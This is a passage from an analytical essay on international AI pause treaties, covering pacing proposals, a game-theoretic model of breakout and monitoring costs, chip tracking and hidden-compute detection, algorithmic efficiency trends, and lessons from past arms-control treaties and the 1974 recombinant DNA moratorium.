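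*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) finds the same weakness in a plan from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. He suggested that companies agree to limit how well their models may predict text, and raise the limit only as their ability to understand and monitor AI improves. Larsen and colleagues support the idea but warn that companies would accumulate discoveries they couldn't use under the limit. A company that broke the limit, or a rival that stole the discoveries, could catch up quickly. They also think today's pretrained models could plausibly become superhuman AI researchers through the second stage of training alone. If so, a treaty that restricted only pretraining might not prevent the danger even if everyone obeyed it.

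In Gan's model, a delay adds knowledge only if it gives researchers more time before the dangerous models arrive. At 0.086 units a month, six extra weeks of research would lower all later danger by about 11%. Two or three extra days would lower it by less than 1%. Anthropic's announcement could achieve more than this, because the employees it moved to alignment might learn more each week. But that benefit would come from moving them, which Anthropic could have done without delaying anything.

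A shorter wait can have a larger effect if it applies to every new model. Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, not to use a new frontier model for research on improving future models until 14 days after training it. Häggström (2026) quotes the promise in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* and considers it hopelessly inadequate. Lifland estimates that, if developers followed this rule throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. That is roughly ten times the effect of the six-week delay in pretraining, because the rule repeatedly slows the process in which each model helps build the next.

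Amodei has proposed a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. Gould and Bostock conclude that these proposals would not provide the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for. They used the AI Futures Project's own forecasting model, so their figures are not an independent check on Lifland's.

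This kind of delay also comes mostly near the end, when the models in use are most capable. The AI Futures Project considers this the best time to slow down, because stronger AI can help with alignment. Gan finds that it can be the worst time if only one country slows down. In his simulation, a rule that makes the leader use older models for research lowers the danger from its own programme but raises the overall probability of catastrophe from 80% to 87%. The leader spends more months with dangerous models in use, while its rival catches up and adds to the danger. Gan keeps the rate of learning constant, so his result leaves out any help from stronger AI. If that help is large, slowing down late could still be worthwhile. A treaty that slowed both countries would also remove much of the danger from the rival.

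## How long a pause can hold before cheating pays

A treaty that pauses AI development in both countries has to deter each of them from restarting in secret. This gets harder over time, even if both comply, because factories keep making AI chips and researchers keep finding better methods. A government that starts cheating in the second year can therefore reach the most advanced level from before the pause in less time than one that starts on the first day.

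In Gan's model, a follower that cheats at the start of the pause would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. The stock of chips keeps growing during the pause, so the possible speed of research doubles every year. After a year in which nobody cheats, the follower could catch up in 8.6 months, and after two years in 5.7. The gap between the two countries' best models stays the same during that time, so comparing the models would not reveal the growing danger.

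The response window is the time a country has to detect a breakout and act before it loses its position, and it shrinks as the pause goes on. Suppose a treaty required inspectors to catch any breakout within ten months. That would be soon enough at the start of the pause, but a year later the follower could overtake the leader before the inspectors' deadline.

### What it costs to deter a breakout

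Gan then asks when two governments would still choose to pause. Each can keep the pause or secretly advance. He values survival at 1 for each country and control over advanced AI at 4. The countries split the 4 evenly unless one wins. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if only one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

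| What happens to a country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| It cheats and gets away with it | 80% × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both countries pause | 90% × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both countries race | 60% × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It pauses while its rival gets away with cheating | 80% × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, each government would cheat. If its rival detects the cheating in time, both resume racing and the government that cheated gets only 1.0 points.

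How often inspectors must succeed depends on the response window. Let *m* be the average number of times a month that inspectors would discover a breakout in progress, and *w* the response window in months. The chance that they miss it for the whole window is e^(−*m* × *w*). A breakout that they miss is worth 2.2 points more than a race, while keeping the agreement is worth 1.5 points more for certain. Cheating therefore doesn't pay if

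e^(−*m* × *w*) × 2.2 ≤ 1.5, which means that *m* × *w* ≥ ln(2.2 / 1.5) = 0.383.

At the start of the pause, when the window is 12 months, inspectors need a detection rate of 0.032 a month. At that rate they would take 31 months on average to notice a breakout, but they would have a 32% chance of noticing it in time, which is enough to deter cheating in this example. Two years later the window is 5.7 months, and they need about twice the detection rate.

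Gan assumes that monitoring costs each country 27 × *m* points. Since a country gains only 1.5 points by cooperating instead of racing, the most it will pay for is 1.5 / 27 = 0.0556 discoveries a month. The critical response window is the point at which the monitoring that deters a breakout costs exactly this much:

0.383 / 0.0556 = 6.89 months.

The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9 of the pause. At month 18, each country has 1.04 points left after paying for inspections, slightly more than it would get from a race. At month 24, it would have only 0.70. Inspectors could still deter cheating then, but both governments would rather race than pay for them.

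### How far the date can move

Gan repeats the calculation with different assumptions, usually changing one at a time. He takes a planned pause of 36 months.

| Change to the example | Cooperation can last until |
|---|---|
| None | month 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | it never starts |
| Inspectors also verify that both countries do equal safety research | month 25.5 |
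| A country needs two months to restart after an alarm | month 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | month 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | it never starts |
| The countries are level, and a 12-month lead is decisive | month 12.4 |

Halving the cost of monitoring would in effect protect the whole pause from cheating, because after month 31.8 the follower could no longer catch up before the leader restarted on schedule.

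Slow decisions can greatly shorten a pause. Officials who receive an odd reading from a data centre have to decide whether it is an accounting error or a sign of a secret project, and then persuade their leaders to act. If this process and the restart together take two months, the agreement becomes eight months shorter.

Shared safety research helps a pause hold by making it more valuable. In Gan's simulation of a 36-month pause, the risk of catastrophe falls by about a third if the follower does as much safety research as the leader. Applying that reduction to the 10% risk in the example raises the value of cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6. Each government then has less reason to cheat and will pay more for inspections, so a response window of 5.4 months is enough. Gan assumes that checking the safety research adds nothing to the cost of inspections, but the agreement would still last longer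 if it added less than about 27%.

An agreement between close rivals is the hardest to sustain. On the first day of a pause, a follower six months behind but with the leader's compute could already catch up in 4.4 months, less than the critical window. If monitoring cost half as much, the critical window would be 3.4 months, and the two countries could at least begin a pause.

With the least monitoring that deters cheating, 68% of breakouts would still succeed. To cut that to 10%, inspectors would need to make 0.19 discoveries a month at the start of the pause. This would cost 5.2 points, more than three times what either country gains from cooperating. Governments would pay for that much monitoring only if it cost less than 30% of Gan's figure.

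The 18.9-month figure comes from an example and is not a forecast. Gan says that no evidence guides the values he puts on survival and control, and the date changes a great deal when he replaces the example's risks with those from his simulations. In the simulations, a race from the start carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, so a threat to restart the race would deter nobody. After about six months of safety research, a race becomes survivable enough for the threat to work, and cooperation can last from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If a race carries only a 28% chance of catastrophe, countries gain so little by cooperating that they stop paying for inspections almost immediately.

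The game also treats each decision separately. Governments that expected to renew the treaty many times would have more to lose by cheating, which could make the treaty last longer, though false alarms could shorten it. Even with these changes, the response window still shrinks as long as a potential cheat's compute keeps growing.

### Plan A's five-year pause

Plan A's pause would last five years, from 2035 to 2040. By Gan's equations, a follower that waited that long before cheating could catch up in just over a month. Plan A also has companies publish their training methods, which would leave the two countries close together in AI capability, and it pauses at a dangerous point. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* cites the plan's own estimate that, on the default path, AI that surpasses top experts is only two months from superintelligence.

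But in Gan's model, a cheater can use all of its country's growing compute. Under Plan A, inspectors would watch almost all the world's chips and would notice at once if a government seized its own data centres. A secret project would have to use chips that inspectors didn't know about. If that hidden stock stayed small and didn't grow, the project could speed up only through better methods, and the response window would shrink much more slowly. A five-year pause could then be possible, but only if inspectors can track almost every chip.

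### Registering chips and inspecting data centres

In *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory compare eight sets of proposals for enforcing an AI agreement. Inspectors would have to track new chips from the factory, monitor known chips, and find hidden ones. The researchers think finding hidden chips is the part most likely to fail.

New chips are easiest to track because few companies can make them, and a secret chip factory is far harder to build than a secret data centre. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that TSMC in Taiwan manufactures about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Only three firms make the fast memory these chips need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Governments could register every new chip and track it until it is installed in an inspected building.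 If tracking failed, they could stop production.

Inspectors could start visiting known data centres immediately. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, describes inspectors counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none are removed. With a more advanced method, each chip would report its own location, and inspectors would need less access.

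It is harder to check what the chips are doing, because people would still be using existing models during a pause, and the same chips can serve customers or train a new model. One simple safeguard is to connect the chips with slow cables. *Article VII* on the If Anyone Builds It website explains that training with 2025 methods requires chips to exchange much more data than running a finished model does, so chips with slow connections can serve customers but are poor at training.

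MIRI has also published a more elaborate design, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, in which devices on the network cables record the data that passes between chips. The owner commits to a record of the work before learning which parts inspectors will check. Inspectors then repeat a random sample of the calculations on computers with no outside connection. If the results don't match, the owner has lied about what the chips were doing.

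This works only if repeating a calculation gives exactly the same result, and often it doesn't. A commenter on the design objected that fixing this would mean rebuilding and freezing much of the software that AI companies use. That would hurt honest users as much as cheats and give everyone a reason to move important work to chips outside the system. In a summary of a podcast about Plan A, Rodriguez and Cox put the initial cost of verification hardware at under $10 billion, plus perhaps 0.1–1% of the cost of each new data centre. Those figures don't include the computing power that users would lose, which was the commenter's concern.

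If these methods work poorly, inspectors can still cut the power and confirm that the chips stay off, so governments can enforce a pause at known data centres. Better methods would let people use more AI during the pause, making it cheaper and easier to continue. They might also ease the conflict between openness and security discussed in the Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025).

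Scher and colleagues propose that governments enforce limits on research by interviewing AI researchers, protecting whistleblowers and using their intelligence services. Inspectors would also check that the smaller training runs that are still permitted use only methods on an approved list. An unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had been doing forbidden research.

### Finding hidden chips

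Nobody has a complete list of the world's AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten use data from the research group Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips and traced 15.7 million of them to a company. They think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Epoch AI had traced just 15% of the total to specific buildings, although it was looking only for large sites and had no inspectors.

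Large data centres are visible in satellite images. A site with 10,000 of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips needs about 10 megawatts of electricity and cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of its size. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four of the smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100s has cooling units like those on a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container.

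Satellite images can also help check what owners declare. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared company announcements with images of two sites, in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis, and found that the announcements did not always match the images.

The owners in that test were not trying to hide their sites. A government that was could build underground or inside a factory that already used a lot of power. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s would need about 130 megawatts, which the reactors on some aircraft carriers could supply, so a military site might not need the public grid. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the largest would be difficult to conceal. Their analysis used only public evidence, and intelligence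 agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Spies and whistleblowers could also reveal a project that satellites could not see.

Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that governments could declare. That makes a treaty look practical, but the remaining 1% of today's stock would still be about 200,000 chips.

*Additional research for Plan A* discusses Plan A's estimates of how many AI chips a determined government could hide. If China began diverting chips a year before the deal, it could keep an estimated 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States clear proof of the diversion. The median estimate is the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. This is a small share only because the scenario has the equivalent of about 200 million H100s in the world by then, half of them used for AI research. The estimate doesn't allow for the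 chance that someone finds the chips later.

With that many chips, the secret project would have about 1.5% of the compute used for research at the frontier. At the rate of algorithmic progress behind Carlsmith's estimates, it could catch up in about four years with a frontier frozen on the day the deal began. That is well after a two-year treaty would end, but before a five-year treaty would.

Plan A's reliance on ever larger training runs gives some protection at first, but that protection weakens after the frontier stops in 2035. Plan A expects lie detectors and better monitoring to have ruled out a secret project by 2040. Nobody has yet built such a lie detector, so it would be unwise to sign a treaty that depends on one.

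The risk also depends on how much warning a government planning to cheat gets. If it expects a treaty, it can set chips aside before anyone counts them. After the count, it would have to steal registered chips or make its own. It also could not quickly build a large site to run them, since Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that even the fastest large projects take up to two years to go from empty land to operation. Registering chips early would therefore make any later pause easier to enforce, even if governments had not yet decided whether to have one.

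### A pause with a minimum breakout time

Most proposals limit how capable AI may become or how much compute a developer may use. The proposal modelled on the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran would instead limit how quickly a skilled, well-funded team could get from permitted AI to dangerous AI, meaning a system that can improve itself without people or help someone attack with a biological weapon.

The proposal sets a target of two to three years for the estimated breakout time. Its author wants at least one year in practice, because governments are slow, and adds the rest because an estimated one year might turn out to be four months.

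Governments could lengthen the breakout time by allowing each developer fewer chips or permitting only weaker models. As a rough example, a pause that permits a more capable model with a given number of chips might be as safe as one that permits a weaker model with twice as many chips. If someone published a much more efficient way to train AI, governments would tighten the limit on chips or withdraw the strongest permitted model.

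This rule addresses the problem in Gan's model that a fixed ceiling gives less protection every month, because a cheat can advance beyond it faster and faster. To keep the breakout time fixed, governments would have to keep lowering the ceiling or reducing the number of chips. That would preserve the response window but make the treaty more burdensome each year.

In September 2026 the author believed that AI was only one or two years from improving itself without people, so a breakout time of two or three years would require developers to start by giving up models they already had. The author's instinct was to destroy the strongest models of both OpenAI and Anthropic. Even that would lengthen the breakout time only to a limited extent, because anyone can download models that are six to eight months behind the leading ones, and no government can recall all the copies.

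Breakout time is also much harder to measure for AI than for uranium. Inspectors in Iran could weigh the uranium and count the centrifuges. A better AI model also helps its owner build the next one, whereas owning enriched uranium does not speed up further enrichment. Governments would have to rely on experts' forecasts and might disagree about whether the breakout time had fallen below the limit. Breakout time is still a useful test for any proposed ceiling. If experts think a secret project could get from the ceiling to dangerous AI in three months, and governments would need six to find it and respond, the ceiling is too high.

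### Ordinary processors and cheaper methods

All these inspections are based on the assumption that dangerous training needs many specialised chips. A cheat might try to use processors that nobody tracks, such as those in home computers and ordinary data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten are confident about tracking new chips, but they leave these processors out of their analysis.

A project that uses worse hardware needs more of it. If, for illustration, an ordinary processor did a thousandth of the work of an H100, a project would need ten million of them to replace 10,000 H100s. Exchanging data among them quickly enough for training would be very hard. A company couldn't easily do this in secret, but a government that controlled large ordinary data centres might have a better chance, especially if new training methods needed less communication between processors.

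More efficient training methods are a bigger threat, because they help every kind of hidden project. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study that found algorithms had become roughly two to six times as efficient every year. The table shows what different rates would mean for inspectors, assuming progress continues at the same speed during the pause.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Where the figure comes from | Time until the same result needs a tenth of the chips |
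|---|---|---|
| 1.35 times | Very small training runs | 7.7 years |
| 2 times | Low end of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 3.3 years |
| 3 times | Scher and colleagues | 2.1 years |
| 6 times | High end of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 1.3 years |

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives the lowest estimate of algorithmic progress. An earlier study had estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient over a decade. The paper's experiments and calculations suggest that much of this gain appears only in large training runs. For runs of 10¹⁶ operations, the gain could be as little as 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain expected from better chips over the same period.

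A small hidden project might benefit much less from published discoveries than a frontier company does, which is encouraging for inspectors. But one H100 could finish a run of 10¹⁶ calculations in under a minute. A secret project with 10,000 H100s would train far larger models and so benefit more from those discoveries.

Most of the table's estimates concern pretraining, so they may understate the total gain in efficiency. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an informal estimate from Anthropic that improvements made after pretraining add another threefold gain each year. Combined with MIRI's threefold figure, that would be a ninefold gain each year, and a project would need only a tenth of the chips after about a year.

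AI could also speed up the search for better methods. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, studies whether AI research could keep accelerating with no extra chips or human researchers. The acceleration continued in 49% of his simulations. The biggest source of uncertainty was how fast efficiency is improving, since existing estimates differ by a factor of ten. Research accelerated indefinitely in none of the simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of those with the fastest.

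A secret project with a fixed stock of chips would be in much the same position, and if it took off in this way, inspectors might have very little time. But Tadepalli counts only the compute needed to run AI researchers, not the chips they would need to run experiments and train new models. A hidden project would be short of chips for both, so the 49% is probably too high for a small one.

A treaty can try to slow the research that could let someone build superintelligence on modest hardware. When the AI Futures Project announced Plan A, one reader objected that researchers who were free to publish would probably discover how to do this, which would make limits on data centres useless. The reader wanted American and Chinese officials to sit in each other's laboratories and keep important discoveries secret. Another reader pointed out that both governments would then know about the discovery,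 and either could secretly use it. Secrecy would keep a dangerous method from criminals and smaller countries, but it would not restore trust between the American and Chinese governments.

Another participant in the discussion suggested severely restricting compute while letting research on algorithms continue, and thought this could often gain 15 to 30 years. This would work only if the shortage of chips also slowed the research. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, they would be 14 million times as efficient after 15 years, and no inspector could find a project that needed so little hardware.

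A short treaty depends much less on limiting research than a long one does. Suppose that training a dangerous model would take 100,000 H100s when a pause begins. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the run would need about 11,000 after two years. Satellites could still just detect a site of that size if nobody had disguised it. After three years, the run would need fewer than 4,000. But progress might not be steady, and another sevenfold jump like the transformer would use up most of the two-year margin for detection at once.

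## What past treaties and research moratoria achieved

Nobody has yet tried to enforce an AI pause, so both sides of the debate look to older agreements for evidence. Sceptics cite the ones that governments broke. MIRI modelled parts of its proposal on many of the same treaties, as MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* explains. In the table, the time to agree runs from the first serious proposal to the signing or the start of the pause.

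| Agreement | Time to agree | How long it lasted | Known cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington naval limits, 1922 | 3 months | nearly 15 years | Japan built overweight ships |
| Nuclear test moratorium, 1958 | 7 months | just under 3 years | disputed |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | over 8 years | still in force | minor leaks of fallout |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 5½ years | still in force | North Korea and a few others |
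| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | nearly 4 years | still in force | a vast Soviet programme |
| START, 1991 | 9 years | 15 years, then a successor until 2026 | disputes, but no large hidden force |
| Pause in recombinant DNA research, 1974 | 1 year | 7 months | none of note |

Only the test moratorium and the DNA pause began as temporary halts, though the naval treaty included a ten-year break in building battleships. These are too few cases for estimating the odds that an AI treaty would succeed, but they show what can go wrong.

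### The battleship treaty

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all planning battleships they could hardly afford. In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by offering to give up 30 ships, half of them still under construction, if the others made cuts too. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Naval Treaties* (2012), the United States gave up 771,000 tons of large warships in the final deal, Britain 591,000 and Japan 415,000. The deal fixed the size of their battleship fleets in the ratio 5:5:3, and France and Italy accepted lower limits.

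The negotiations for the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty took only 90 days, according to a U.S. Naval Institute history. It helped that American codebreakers were reading Japan's cables and that all the governments wanted to save money. *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary of the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty* (Costlow, 2022) quotes Japan's navy minister, who knew he would never get the 16 large ships he had planned and wanted a chance to scrap the plan. Costlow, a former Pentagon official, concludes that arms treaties usually just confirm what governments have already decided.

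His own evidence suggests this treaty did more. Japan's naval leaders thought they needed a fleet 70% as large as America's, and accepted 60% only because they expected to lose an open race. The treaty also assured each government that the others would make cuts.

The limits on battleships held, but navies competed with other ships instead. They built heavy cruisers and submarines, whose numbers the treaty did not limit, and converted unfinished warships into aircraft carriers. Somogyi and Blanton (2022), in *The Washington Naval Treaty*, think the limits did a lot to encourage the carriers that later dominated war at sea. A conference in 1927 failed to agree on limits for cruisers, but another in 1930 succeeded. A limit on pretraining alone could likewise push AI companies to shift their efforts to later stages of training.

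Japan also cheated on the weight of its ships. Naval Gazing (2018), a specialist blog, calls the Mogami-class cruisers probably the worst case. The blog still concludes that the 1922 treaty stopped the arms race then under way and reduced spending.

The system ended because Japan no longer wanted it. Many Japanese officers saw the unequal ratio as an insult, and a gunman fatally wounded the prime minister who had pushed through the 1930 agreement. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would leave. The economic argument had also reversed. In 1921 politicians believed that cutting military budgets would restore prosperity, but by the mid-1930s they had found that building warships could revive a weak economy.

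The countries bound by the treaty knew when it would end and could prepare. British designers began designing battleships in 1933 that shipyards could start building on 1 January 1937, the first day without limits, according to Naval Gazing's *The King George V class*. Japan soon began two large carriers that would not have to meet the treaty's limits, and both took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor.

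Costlow argues that the treaties left America and Britain slow to rearm, which tempted Japan to attack while Japan was still strong enough. Congress had hesitated to pay for ships that the next conference might ban. Henry Stimson, who led the American delegation in 1930, said that Congress, the president and the public had held back construction, not the treaty. The evidence mostly supports him. As late as 1936, the United States did not plan to reach its treaty limit until 1942, so the limit was not holding it back. But Costlow may be right that the hope of further treaties did some harm. Careful AI developers could make the same mistake if they expected governments to renew a pause while a rival was preparing for it to end.

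### The nuclear test moratorium

Between 1953 and 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain exploded 231 nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, and people around the world grew afraid of the fallout. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) uses declassified documents to describe what followed. In March 1958 the Soviets announced that they would stop testing. That summer, scientists from both sides met in Geneva and estimated that 170 monitoring posts could detect 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons, about a third the size of the Hiroshima bomb. The day after they finished their report, President Eisenhower offered to stop testing for one year while diplomats negotiated a permanent ban.

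All three countries hurried to test more weapons before the talks opened on 31 October. The Soviets continued for a few days afterwards, and then the testing stopped. Eisenhower (1958) complained about the late Soviet tests in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*.

The United States extended its one-year promise not to test nuclear weapons by two months, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Meeting*, and then let it lapse. In his *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, Eisenhower (1959) said that the country was free to resume testing but would give notice first, and that its laboratories would continue weapons research. All three countries refrained from testing for another 20 months without any firm commitment.

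On 30 August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union announced that it was resuming nuclear tests. By late November it had conducted almost fifty, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. The State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament* records a meeting at which American officials discussed how the Soviets had managed this. The Soviets had probably been organising the tests since the spring, and had worked hard on new designs since 1958.

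Whether the Soviets cheated by resuming nuclear tests is debatable, because no treaty or formal promise was in force by then. A senator quoted in *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, a record of the Senate's 1963 debate, called the moratorium "merely a de facto suspension" and noted that American laboratories had hired more staff while it lasted. The United States tested a weapon underground two weeks after the Soviets resumed, but took almost eight months to resume atmospheric tests.

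Glenn Seaborg, who ran the US Atomic Energy Commission, was most worried that a real treaty would have allowed the same preparations. The officials at the meeting could not think of a clause that would prevent them. One suggested that the United States prepare too, but Seaborg thought this was not feasible, and another official agreed that it would be hard for the country to prepare for something it had promised not to do. An AI treaty would face the same problem if companies or governments could design new models during a pause and train them all as soon as it ended.

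The moratorium did slow weapons research. Seaborg told President Kennedy that American laboratories had learned about as much as they could from their last tests, and that in most areas they could not make much more progress without new ones. This supports Belrose's view that research stalls without experiments, but it also suggests that a halt in training would slow capability research. But much of the gain was temporary. In 1961 and 1962 the two superpowers tested more than 200 weapons, almost as many as the three countries had exploded in the atmosphere in the six years before the halt.

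### How the 1963 treaty became possible

Negotiators came close to a treaty while the moratorium lasted. By the spring of 1960 they had agreed to ban all tests except small underground ones, which they would suspend temporarily. At a summit in May, their leaders still had to settle how long that suspension would last and how many inspections to allow. On 1 May the Soviets shot down an American spy plane, and the chance of reaching a treaty at the summit was lost.

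Inspections remained the main obstacle. Instruments outside the Soviet Union could not always distinguish a small underground test from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to visit suspicious sites. They first asked for about 20 visits a year and later for eight to ten. Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, would accept only two or three, and sometimes none. He later wrote that inspectors would have found out how weak his country was. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records that the two sides once disagreed about whether an American had offered two to four visits or eight to ten, in a conversation held without an interpreter.

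After the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy and Khrushchev were keener to agree on a nuclear test ban. In July 1963 they left underground tests out of the ban, which removed the need for inspections. According to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, negotiations had begun more than eight years earlier, and the last round took 12 days.

The Limited Test Ban Treaty is still in force. The superpowers stopped testing in the atmosphere, but France and China refused to join and kept doing so for years. Radioactive dust sometimes escaped from the superpowers' underground tests. The National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013) describes a "gentlemen's agreement" between the two governments not to criticise each other in public over these possible breaches.

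However, the treaty did little to slow the arms race, because underground testing became routine. The Nuclear Museum quotes the State Department's view that it had little practical effect on weapons development but set a precedent for later agreements. Governments had found a lasting solution to the fallout, which other countries could detect from outside, but they kept competing underground, where nobody could easily check. An AI treaty might have the same result if it covered large data centres but not research on algorithms.

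### North Korea and the spread of nuclear weapons

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is meant to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons. American officials began sounding out their allies in late 1962, and governments signed the treaty in 1968. They could assign inspections to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which had existed since 1957. As MIRI points out, there is no such agency for AI.

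In 1963, Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine countries have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably deserves some of the credit, but so do the superpowers' protection of their allies and the cost of building a bomb. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the treaty, so they did not violate it by building nuclear weapons.

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not accept full inspections until 1992. Inspectors soon found signs that it had made more plutonium than it had declared. In 1993 it announced that it would leave the treaty, then suspended its withdrawal before the notice period ended. In 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme in exchange for fuel oil and two new power reactors.

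Inspectors monitored the frozen site under that deal for eight years. In 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly trying to enrich uranium, the other route to a bomb, and the deal collapsed. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006. Finke notes that many governments still don't recognise its withdrawal, but this hasn't affected its arsenal.

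A long response window helps little if governments are unwilling to act. Inspectors noticed the problem 14 years before North Korea's test, but nobody found an acceptable way to respond, because North Korea could have devastated Seoul with artillery and China did not want its neighbour to collapse.

### The secret Soviet germ weapons programme

Britain proposed a ban on biological weapons in 1968. The United States gave up its programme the following year, partly because it already had nuclear weapons. In 1972 governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections.

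The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its weapons programme. Tens of thousands of people worked on it, many of them at institutes that claimed to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but lacked proof. Russia admitted to the programme only in 1992, under President Boris Yeltsin.

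The Biological Weapons Convention is the strongest historical evidence for sceptics of an AI treaty. The United States, the more open country, complied, while the more secretive Soviet Union cheated for about twenty years. Governments later tried to add inspections, but the talks failed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft.

Germ weapons are unusually easy to hide, since a laboratory that makes them can look much like one that makes vaccines. Large AI projects are easier to spot, but inspectors would face much the same problem if better algorithms let developers do the same work with a few hundred chips.

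### START and the promises to Ukraine

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) had the thorough inspections that the biological treaty lacked. The United States and the Soviet Union opened talks in 1982. The Soviets walked out the next year to protest new American missiles in Europe and returned in 1985. The two countries signed in 1991, after what MIRI describes as nine years of intermittent negotiation, and the treaty took effect in 1994.

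The START I treaty, signed in 1991, limited the United States and the Soviet Union to 6,000 long-range nuclear warheads each, on 1,600 missiles and bombers. Each country had more than 10,000 such warheads at the time. They exchanged lists of their weapons, told each other when they moved them, and sent inspectors to each other's bases. The treaty ran for its full 15 years even though the Soviet Union broke up soon after signing it.

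Negotiators needed only about a year to agree on START I's main successor, New START, in 2010, because they could reuse much of what they had learned about inspections. New START lowered each country's limit to 1,550 deployed warheads. Inspections stopped during the 2020 pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine, and accused the United States of violations. When the treaty expired in February 2026, the two countries had no replacement.

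The United States and Russia could now race again, but they would start with far fewer weapons than they had in 1991 because they have dismantled thousands of missiles and bombers. The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–61 involved no dismantling, so the Soviet Union could resume testing whenever it was ready. An AI treaty that only switched off chips would be similarly easy to reverse.

When the Soviet Union broke up, some of its warheads were in Ukraine. Ukraine agreed to give them up, and in Budapest in 1994 Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders, but not to defend it. If an aggressor threatened it with nuclear weapons, they would take the matter to the United Nations Security Council, where Russia has a veto. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. After that, a country asked to give up its AI chips would probably want more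 than a written assurance.

### The pause in recombinant DNA research

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut genes out of one organism and join them to the DNA of another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried that they might accidentally create a dangerous microbe. After a year of discussion, Paul Berg and ten other American scientists published a letter in July 1974 asking colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or adding genes from animal viruses.

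The letter had no legal force, but scientists seem to have followed it almost everywhere. In February 1975 about 140 of them met at Asilomar, in California, and agreed that most of the work could restart if laboratories matched their precautions to the danger. For riskier experiments, researchers would use sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside. The meeting's participants left a few experiments off limits.

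The US National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into formal rules in 1976 and could withhold funding from laboratories that broke them. The rules did not bind private companies, but companies generally followed them. Over the next few years, researchers found that most of the experiments were safer than they had feared, and officials relaxed the rules.

The 1974 moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments is the best example of a short pause that led to lasting safety measures. But the scientists at Asilomar deliberately discussed only laboratory accidents, not biological weapons, and the Soviet weapons programme was secretly starting to use the new techniques at the time.

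### Why some pauses led to lasting rules

The biologists succeeded partly because everyone wanted to get back to work, and agreeing on safety rules was the quickest way to do so. They also only had to decide which precautions suited which experiments, not prove that all genetic engineering was safe. They already had a funding agency that could enforce the rules.

The naval treaty and the North Korean nuclear freeze did not resolve the underlying conflicts. Japan still wanted to dominate East Asia, and North Korea still wanted a weapon to deter the United States. Both countries left the agreements once they thought they could do better without the restrictions, and no other constraints remained.

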